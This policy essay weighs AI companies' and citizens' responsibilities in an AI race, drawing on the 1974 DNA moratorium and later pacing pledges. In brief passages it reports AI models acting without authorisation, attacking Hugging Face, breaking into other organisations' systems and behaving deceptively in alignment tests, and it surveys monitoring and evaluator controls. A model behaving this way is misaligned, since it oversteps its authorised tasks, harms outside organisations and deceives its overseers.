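In July 1974, competing biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. A few laboratories had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms. One kind of experiment might use the technique to give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other might spread genes from animal viruses. Paul Berg of Stanford, who signed the letter with ten colleagues, had already put off an experiment that might have carried genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, after other scientists objected. Two other signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped to invent the technique and stood to gain a great deal by continuing.

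As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger, and that some experiments should wait. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it paid.

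The moratorium worked partly because the people who asked for it were among those best able to do the experiments, so their own restraint achieved much of what they wanted. They also gave up little, since the moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment for some months and left them free to do other research. A scientist who broke it would have gained little, because scientists get credit only for what they publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Public funders could also have withdrawn their money. In the terms Askell and colleagues use for companies, trust was high, and both exposure and the advantage of racing alone were low.

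The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda and gave the public little say, and the dangers later turned out to be smaller than many had feared. Berg himself doubted that scientists could easily repeat the conference. He wrote in 2008 that most of those involved in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but that many biologists by then worked for companies. AI researchers are in a harder position still, because they need their employers' computers for the riskiest experiments, and a company can keep a training run secret for months.

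### What 1,386 AI employees asked for

The closest thing to Berg's letter in the AI race is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories warn that automating AI research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

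Some of the employees who signed are senior leaders, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In Zheng's example, professors write to the dean, but several of these signatories hold positions closer to the dean's.

The statement doesn't commit its signatories to anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they aren't asking any company to slow down now. The article quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, named the experiments and stopped doing them.

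There are good reasons for the difference. A junior researcher can't pause a company's training run, and a statement that required sacrifices would have attracted fewer names. The statement they signed also gave each company's staff evidence that staff at rival companies were worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In an assurance game, that kind of knowledge can make restraint more likely. The statement also gave politicians something to cite. A week later, in a press release titled *STATEMENT*, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the request and called for mandatory rules.

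But the signatories could have made a conditional promise. For example, they could have agreed to refuse work on any model that had failed a particular safety test, once half the senior researchers at each of five companies had signed. Nobody would have risked anything until enough people had signed to make firing them impractical. The executives had less excuse for promising nothing, because they could change their own companies' plans. Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and his position allowed him to start that work.

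### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

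Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still has shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how the race looks from inside than of any particular wrongdoing.

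Coxon's departure got far more attention than Rotblat's. The post had more than 115 million views by the following day, though some people surely viewed it more than once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. It was harder to dismiss Coxon as disgruntled once a senior colleague who was staying had agreed.

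It is less clear whether the resignation changed what the companies did. Amodei's essay on pacing appeared four days later, and the heads of rival companies soon voiced support. But Amodei had already signed the July statement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month, so he had other reasons to write the essay. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, lists the resignation among the events leading up to the essay and sees the sequence as helping Anthropic win rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Even if Trent is right about Anthropic's interests, they don't explain why Coxon gave up his shares.

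The argument that careful people should stay is stronger for Hubinger than for Coxon, as long as Anthropic acts on what Hubinger's team finds. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so by leaving he withdrew skills that made Anthropic's models more capable. Hubinger works on making those models safe, and if he left, the company would probably keep building them with less safety work. If his team reported a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, he would have much less reason to stay.

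## What citizens owe for their state's part in a race

Few people work for an AI company and could resign from it. But hundreds of millions live under governments that are trying to win the AI race on their behalf, and most of them help pay for the effort.

Suppose the American government, afraid of falling behind China, skips the usual tests on a military AI system. The system goes wrong and shuts down hospitals across Kenya, doing $27 billion of damage. If the United States pays compensation, it will cost each American adult about $100, including those who marched against the project. They might owe the money because the failure was partly their fault, or for a reason unrelated to fault.

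### Guilt and political responsibility

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, thought people could be responsible for things they hadn't done, but not guilty of them. She argued that guilt is strictly personal and concerns something a person did. In her essay *Collective Responsibility*, she recalled that when Germans cried "We are all guilty" after the war, they mostly helped to excuse the people who were. In the Kenyan case, blaming the whole nation would likewise help to excuse the official who waived the tests.

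For Arendt, political responsibility comes from belonging to a community. Herzog concludes from this, in *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility*, that once a government takes office, people who voted against it are as responsible for its policies as people who voted for it. Arendt allowed one excuse, complete powerlessness. She didn't expect ordinary Germans to resist Nazi rule actively, but she thought only those who withdrew from public life altogether could stay clear of its crimes.

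Young based her social connection model on Arendt's distinction between guilt and responsibility, but she thought it a mystification to hold people responsible merely for belonging to a nation. She argued that they are responsible because they help keep an unjust structure going. She also objected that Arendt's political responsibility looks backward, as guilt does. Arendt's version explains why Americans might owe Kenya money, and Young's why they should stop the next government from skipping the tests.

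Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, argues that Arendt never separated responsibility from blame as sharply as Young did. Arendt also wrote of a "responsibility for the world", which Beck takes to imply that people with some power who refuse this responsibility can deserve blame. Arendt thought many Germans were guilty of thoughtlessness, meaning they refused to question themselves about right and wrong. This seems a fair standard for much milder cases too. An American who heard the AI companies' own warnings in September 2026 and never wondered whether they were true is open to a little criticism, though far less than the official who waived the tests.

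### Whether a state acts for its citizens

In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), the political theorist Anna Stilz argues that citizens of a legitimate democratic state authorise what it does, even when they disagree with it. Nobody's rights are secure without a state to define and enforce them. If a state protects its citizens' basic rights and gives them a say, they have good reason to want it to act for them, whether or not they agreed to it. They therefore share a duty to repair its wrongs, but this doesn't make them blameworthy. Her main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and her argument covers Americans who opposed it.

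*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) replies that Stilz's argument works only for acts that are wrong but excusable, and that the invasion of Iraq wasn't excusable. The same doubt arises in the Kenyan case. If officials had good evidence that China was about to deploy something similar, skipping the tests might be an excusable mistake. If they ignored their own engineers, it wouldn't be excusable, and under Stilz's account the citizens would owe nothing. It would be odd for Kenya's claim on American taxpayers to weaken because the American government had behaved worse.

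The political philosopher Avia Pasternak argues in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* that citizens have a duty to pay because they take part in their state. People act together when each intends to do their part in something they share, and they can then claim some of the benefits and owe some of the repairs. Pasternak argues that most citizens of democracies do this when they pay taxes, obey the law and vote. They needn't support every policy, just as club members needn't support every committee decision. They also needn't have chosen to be citizens. Most people don't feel that their place in their family was forced on them, even though they didn't choose it, and surveys find that most people in democracies see their citizenship as an important part of who they are.

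Pasternak would therefore ask the Americans who marched against the project to pay their $100. She would rather charge only those to blame, but expects this will usually be impractical or raise too little money. Her account also covers secret programmes, as long as citizens know their government has such programmes and still willingly take part in the state. This matters for military AI, since most citizens will never learn what their government has built.

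Critics have pointed out that people can set conditions on taking part. An American might accept her role as a citizen only as long as her government never puts an untested AI system in charge of weapons. If she campaigns against the project and loses, it seems unfair to treat her campaigning as evidence that she helped bring the project about. She may still have a duty to help get rid of it, but Young's model can explain that duty without making her one of the project's authors. The $100 is harder to explain this way. The best reason for charging her may be that Kenya needs the money and the tax system can't sort citizens by the conditions they privately set.

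The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are part of the state. In *Not in Their Name* (2019) she argues that a state can be to blame only if it is an agent that can make consistent decisions in light of moral judgements. A government can do this, but millions of loosely coordinated voters can't. On her view, then, the Australian state consists of its roughly 300,000 officials and employees, who all share culpability for what it does in proportion to their position and influence. In the Kenyan case, the official who waived the tests would bear a great deal of culpability and a postal clerk very little.

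Pasternak objects that the clerk has hardly more to do with the decision than a taxpayer does. Lawford-Smith replies that the clerk chose the job, whereas citizens can't choose whether to pay tax. That is a reasonable way to decide who is to blame. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Pasternak doesn't think most citizens are to blame either. Her 2021 book, *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, argues only that they should accept part of the cost.

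Lawford-Smith's account of complicity is less convincing. She holds that a citizen is complicit only if her vote or taxes make a difference to what the state does. But the hospital example showed that someone can help cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

The answer may also vary from one state to another. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether voters are part of the state that wages a war or signs a treaty. They agree on the relevant factors, which include whether voters choose the options the state considers, whether they share goals, and how much influence each one has. The case for including voters is weaker where officials have wide discretion, and stronger where citizens decide through discussion instead of just adding up votes. Both think Swiss voters are part of the Swiss state. American voters have much less control over AI policy. They didn't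 vote on the chip export rules that took effect in November 2026, and a president can reject a slowdown without asking them.

### Voters who keep a government in office

Eric Beerbohm, in *In Our Name* (2012), holds voters to a higher standard. Citizens who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are "coprincipals" in it. More often, they are accessories because they elect representatives who then do wrong. Each vote changes the final count, and a large majority can help a president claim a mandate. People who voted for the loser also bear some responsibility, because they support and benefit from the institutions through which the winner acts. Not voting doesn't remove responsibility, since people can be accessories through inaction or ignorance.

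Beerbohm thinks citizens should try to reduce their "complicity footprint". They must protest against injustice when they see it, and work out some rough principles of justice to guide their votes. They can test these principles by talking to friends or reading arguments they disagree with, and don't have to attend meetings. On AI, this might mean deciding how much danger to foreigners, if any, they would accept to keep a lead over China. A voter who has never thought about this can easily help elect someone who accepts a great deal of danger.

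A review of *In Our Name* objects that voters can't foresee most of what a representative will do or see much of it afterwards. It also cautions that citizens may become too concerned with avoiding complicity themselves, when better institutions would do more to prevent injustice. Both objections are weaker when voters re-elect a government whose record they know.

In November 2004, during the second year of the Iraq War, about 62 million Americans voted to re-elect George W. Bush. The month before, the chief American weapons inspector had reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of the banned weapons that Bush had given as a main reason for invading. In *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, van der Linden (2014) argues that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for voting, as a political collective, to continue the war. He also credits the model with directing Americans'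 attention beyond one war to the "war machine" that makes such wars more likely, including their country's overseas bases. For AI, that would mean looking beyond one reckless project to the standing programmes and contracts that would produce another.

The objection is strong, but blaming the American people as a whole goes too far. About 59 million people voted for John Kerry, and some of Bush's voters cared mainly about other things. Kerry had himself voted to authorise the war, so the choice wasn't simply between continuing it and ending it. Criticising individual voters for what they knew and ignored is fairer. In 2024 few voters could have known how a president would respond to calls for a slower AI race, because the heads of the leading companies hadn't yet made them. Anyone who votes in 2028 can know that Trump rejected those calls, and can ask the candidates what they would do.

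### Four citizens

The table applies these accounts to an American voter, a Chinese citizen without a free vote, a Dutch citizen and a citizen of Malawi, which has no significant part in the AI race. Its premise is that a racing government has done something unjust but excusable. Lawford-Smith would find none of the four culpable unless they worked for that government.

| | Stilz: does the state act for them? | Pasternak: do they owe part of the cost? | Beerbohm: are they accessories? | Young: must they help to change the race? |
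|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen | No | Probably not | Not as a voter | Yes, as far as is safe |
| Dutch citizen | For Dutch policy | For Dutch policy | For Dutch policy | Yes |
| Malawian citizen | Not in the race | No | No | Only if connected in another way |

It is hardest to say what Chinese citizens owe. Pasternak discusses Iraq, which had to pay reparations for invading Kuwait in 1990. Many Iraqis took part in their state by serving in the army or joining rallies, but under Saddam Hussein's repression and indoctrination, most had no real chance to consider whether they wanted to belong to it. China in 2026 is less brutal than Iraq was then, and many Chinese people are proud of their country. But censorship makes it difficult to know what they would think if they could hear every side, so their pride is weak evidence that they owe anything.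 If a Chinese AI project did great harm abroad, Pasternak would rather pursue the people to blame than impose the cost on the whole population. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory would still have the responsibilities that come with the job.

The Dutch government decides which countries may buy ASML's chip-making machines, though the Netherlands isn't competing to build the best model. Since 2019 it hasn't allowed the most advanced machines to go to China. People dispute whether this policy adds to the race or helps to slow it, so we would have to show that it was wrong before asking Dutch citizens to answer for it. They have some power to change it. In the Urgenda climate case, 886 Dutch citizens joined the environmental group Urgenda in suing their government, and won.

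The Malawian may become a participant by paying for a chatbot, though her contribution would be tiny. As a citizen she bears no responsibility for the race, but this is little benefit to her, since a catastrophe could kill her as easily as anyone in California. Arendt thought that stateless refugees had lost all political responsibility, and she saw this as a sign of how completely they had lost their place in the world.

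In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) take five principles from the debate over climate change and ask how each would divide responsibility for guiding AI's development. Under the principles of effectiveness and ability, most of it would fall on governments, large companies and experts. Desert gives a similar result if the people who create the risks deserve the responsibility for managing them. But equality and need can favour giving more responsibility to people who are vulnerable to AI, because responsibility should bring influence. For example, it would be irrational and unfair for an organisation to make its board responsible for its finances without letting the board make financial decisions.

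Persson and Hedlund accept that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. They add that ability can grow, so if there is good reason for vulnerable people to have more responsibility, others should help them gain the knowledge and power it requires. This is a sensible demand on governments. Telling the Malawian that she is responsible for the future of AI would achieve nothing if nobody in Washington or Beijing has to listen to her. A seat for her government in negotiations over an AI treaty would be more useful.

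### What one vote is worth

The American voter has more influence than the other three, but still very little. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election to calculate the chance that a voter's state would be both needed for victory and tied. On average, a voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In a few states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

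Suppose the better candidate would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by agreeing to joint inspections with China. Electing that candidate would save 8 million lives in expectation. An average vote, with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, would then save about 0.13 lives in expectation, or one life for every seven or eight votes. With New Mexico's odds, each vote would save 0.8 lives in expectation.

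Only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so almost all of the benefit goes to people who can't vote in the election. A voter who counted only American lives would therefore put the value of an average vote at about 0.006.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate it well. It is also not obvious which candidate is better. One might slow American companies and let a less careful Chinese project take the lead, while the other might do the reverse. If a voter has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, the expected value of the vote falls by four-fifths, to about 0.027 lives, because a mistaken vote does as much harm as a correct one does good. A voter who guesses achieves nothing on average. This gives some practical support to Beerbohm's view that citizens have to think before they vote.

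The calculation also leaves out the president's other policies, the generations who would never be born after an extinction, and any effect a vote has without deciding the result, such as adding to a mandate. It doesn't measure blame either. Someone who knowingly supports a reckless candidate in a safe state does less expected harm than someone who does so in New Mexico, but is no less open to criticism.

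Even 0.13 lives is a lot for an hour or two of queuing, if the assumptions are roughly right. But a company can do far more. The laboratory in the earlier example could have saved 40 million lives in expectation by withdrawing, about 300 million times as many.

### What citizens have done

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI to develop more carefully. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness, about four in five adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently want both if rivals slow down too, or if America's lead is large enough. But a politician can cite either result, and the survey didn't show which goal people would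 give up if they had to choose.

Public opinion may already have affected the companies. The heads of the leading American developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that data centres were unpopular, that people were panicking about doom scenarios, and that legislators had suddenly noticed they could gain by cracking down. Some legislators were begging the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on others' terms. This is a journalist's reading of the companies' motives, but it shows how citizens might influence a race without casting a deciding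 vote.

Citizens have affected the race most directly by opposing data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most objected to noise, higher electricity bills or the use of scarce water, not to the speed of AI research. The effect on the race depends less on their motives than on whether the developer can build somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested, but the developer kept planning to build it outside the city limits. Scattered protests may therefore do little more than move construction elsewhere, though opposition in enough places at once could slow it.

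AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence voters before the midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that opposed strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

The Democrats won the midterms in November. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried that the result would slow the construction of data centres. Midterms usually go against the president's party and voters had many other concerns, so the result shouldn't be read as a vote to slow the AI race. Some leading Democrats also talk about beating China to AI, so a citizen who wanted a slower race had to find out what her own candidates thought rather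 than just vote for a party.

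## Judging whether a participant has done its part

AI companies can all say they want a slower race and mean very different things by it. Outsiders can check much of what a company does, but not what it intends.

### Five questions

Suppose laboratory A announces that every hospital system ought to get twelve weeks of testing. A hospital or a journalist who wants to know whether A is doing its part can ask:

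- Did A bear a cost, such as lost sales?
- Is its promise specific, and can outsiders inspect whether A keeps it?
- Did it invite B and C to match it?
- When somebody proposed a binding rule, did A support it or try to weaken it?
- Does the rest of its conduct fit its words?

How much a laboratory gives up matters because it helps to distinguish sincere laboratories from insincere ones. Suppose we initially think A is as likely to be sincere as not. If 95 percent of sincere laboratories and 90 percent of insincere ones would sign a statement in favour of longer testing, A's signature raises the probability that it is sincere from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If 40 percent of sincere laboratories but only 5 percent of insincere ones would delay a product by six weeks, a delay by A raises that probability from 50 percent to about 89 percent.

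The duty is to change the conditions of the race, so we have to ask about rivals and rules as well as sincerity. A could show its sincerity by giving up a lot of money and still leave B and C with exactly the same reasons to hurry.

Companies fall short on these questions in some familiar ways. They make promises that require no sacrifice. They call for rules that hurt only their rivals, as A would if it already had a large testing department and asked for a law requiring one. Such a law might still protect patients, so a better test is whether A also supports rules that would burden A itself. Companies also say they would hold back if there were an agreement, but have never tried to get one.

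### The plan of 12 September

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of its rivals.

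That first step does well on most of the questions because it is fairly specific, Anthropic took it alone, and Amodei wanted a binding rule to back it up. The rest of the plan committed Anthropic to much less. Amodei explained that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, but he didn't say how many weeks that would be. He said it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

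His rivals' endorsements were vaguer still. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), responded to the essay by writing "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The endorsements may have made each company a little more confident that the others would hold back, but none of the three men said what his company would do differently. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say whether a company has broken its promise.

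Late that night David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself, or an election-season trick.

This is a fair test of whether the companies would give something up. Anthropic had partly answered it in June by arguing that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. That is a good argument against one company stopping indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a delay shorter than the company's lead.

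Before Sacks wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun slowing or pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping altogether, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September. Anthropic's largest delay came in late November, about four weeks after the midterms. That timing counts against an election-season trick, but not against regulatory capture, since Congress was still considering what rules to pass.

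### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He applies this objection in particular to the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expects evaluators to end up like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

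Pay is one of the mechanisms Karpf has in mind. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If the company pays them as much as its engineers, they depend on it for their income. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the best-known evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

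By the end of November Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. There was also some evidence by then that evaluators could publish awkward findings. METR's researchers had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that the company, which was calling for a slowdown, was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

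But publishing a finding is easier than stopping a training run. Gyges's complaint about authority remains valid until evaluators have some power that Anthropic can't withdraw, and only a law is likely to give them that. Amodei himself asks for such a law, which would require all leading companies to admit evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

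- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord has no legal force, although the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

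The accord is more specific than the endorsements of 12 September. An outsider can find out whether a company has a board committee and an outside auditor, but can't easily tell whether either is any good. All the signatories also made the same promises at once, so none had to go first. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord required the least of Nvidia, because Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that would have to do the work.

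The signatories' later statements are also informative. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Sacks had demanded restraint seventeen days earlier, and the accord contained almost none. A company that now cites the accord as a reason for Congress not to act will be using a voluntary promise to weaken a binding rule.

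### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had asked for binding rules for years, so its critics were surprised by the bill it was circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

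If officials expected a model to help someone injure 40 people and do $900 million of damage, they would have no power under the draft to block the model. The word "imminent" might matter even more, because officials reviewing a new model may have good reason to expect a disaster without knowing when it will happen.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They wouldn't need a licence, and the laboratory could pay them as long as the amount didn't depend on their findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, another race to the bottom. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the AI publication Transformer, judged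 it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House.

In Anthropic's defence, its thresholds for damage and injury matched those in California's AI laws, and a company may think a modest bill is more likely to pass. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei took a stronger position on most of the disputed points. He now wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training runs that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process. Mowshowitz quotes his view that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further.

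The difference has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may ask for more in public than in private. An essay can't show which is true, but the text of the rewritten bill could, if it becomes public. Until then, Anthropic's record on binding rules is mixed, and the record would have looked better than it was if nobody had leaked the draft.

### What Anthropic paused

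The same essay described several measures that news reports sometimes failed to distinguish. CyberScoop quotes Amodei on two that concern finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

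Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers could go on using all the models already on sale.

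Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei defended a six-week training delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half its lead. Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, estimates that the delay would put off dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay.

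Both could be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is measuring how much it slows AI. A delay can hurt one company a lot and still slow AI as a whole very little. METR's finding also suggests that the slowdown would be small. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as last year, it could stop all its research for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress this year as last.

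It is also hard to say how much the company gave up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. That is a sacrifice, and it may last longer than the delay. But Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption. Still, if delays raise share prices, insincere companies have a reason to announce them too, and the next delay will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

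Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Lifland finds the wait more useful than the training delay. He estimates that, if Anthropic kept it up, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

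A company can reasonably do less alone than it would accept under a law that binds everyone. But Anthropic could have taken a middle course, such as offering to wait 60 days once two named rivals agreed to do the same. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wanted others to match its training delay, but rivals can ignore an open invitation more easily than an offer with specific terms.

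Some safety advocates had given up on the company by then. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Evidence that Anthropic races more carefully than others won't satisfy critics who think any race to superintelligence is indefensible, and these five questions can't settle that disagreement.

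### OpenAI's shelved model and its proposed limits

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI dropped the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

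OpenAI surely lost some sales by holding the model back, but a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers seem to have waited weeks rather than years. Any careful company also owes it to its customers to hold back a model that fails its own tests, whether or not it is in a race. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so under pressure. Its decision did less to change that pressure, though rivals who saw it lose a launch have a little more reason to believe that it will hold back again.

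The rest of OpenAI's record is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026), it introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An inspector could check whether the system meets that limit. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Karpf had criticised Amodei for not being worried enough to delay Anthropic's own share sale, so by that standard OpenAI did better. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also expect growth. Basu also notes a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed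 the warnings. If that is accurate, OpenAI's failure was worse than the one it has more or less admitted, which was being slow to connect the warnings.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

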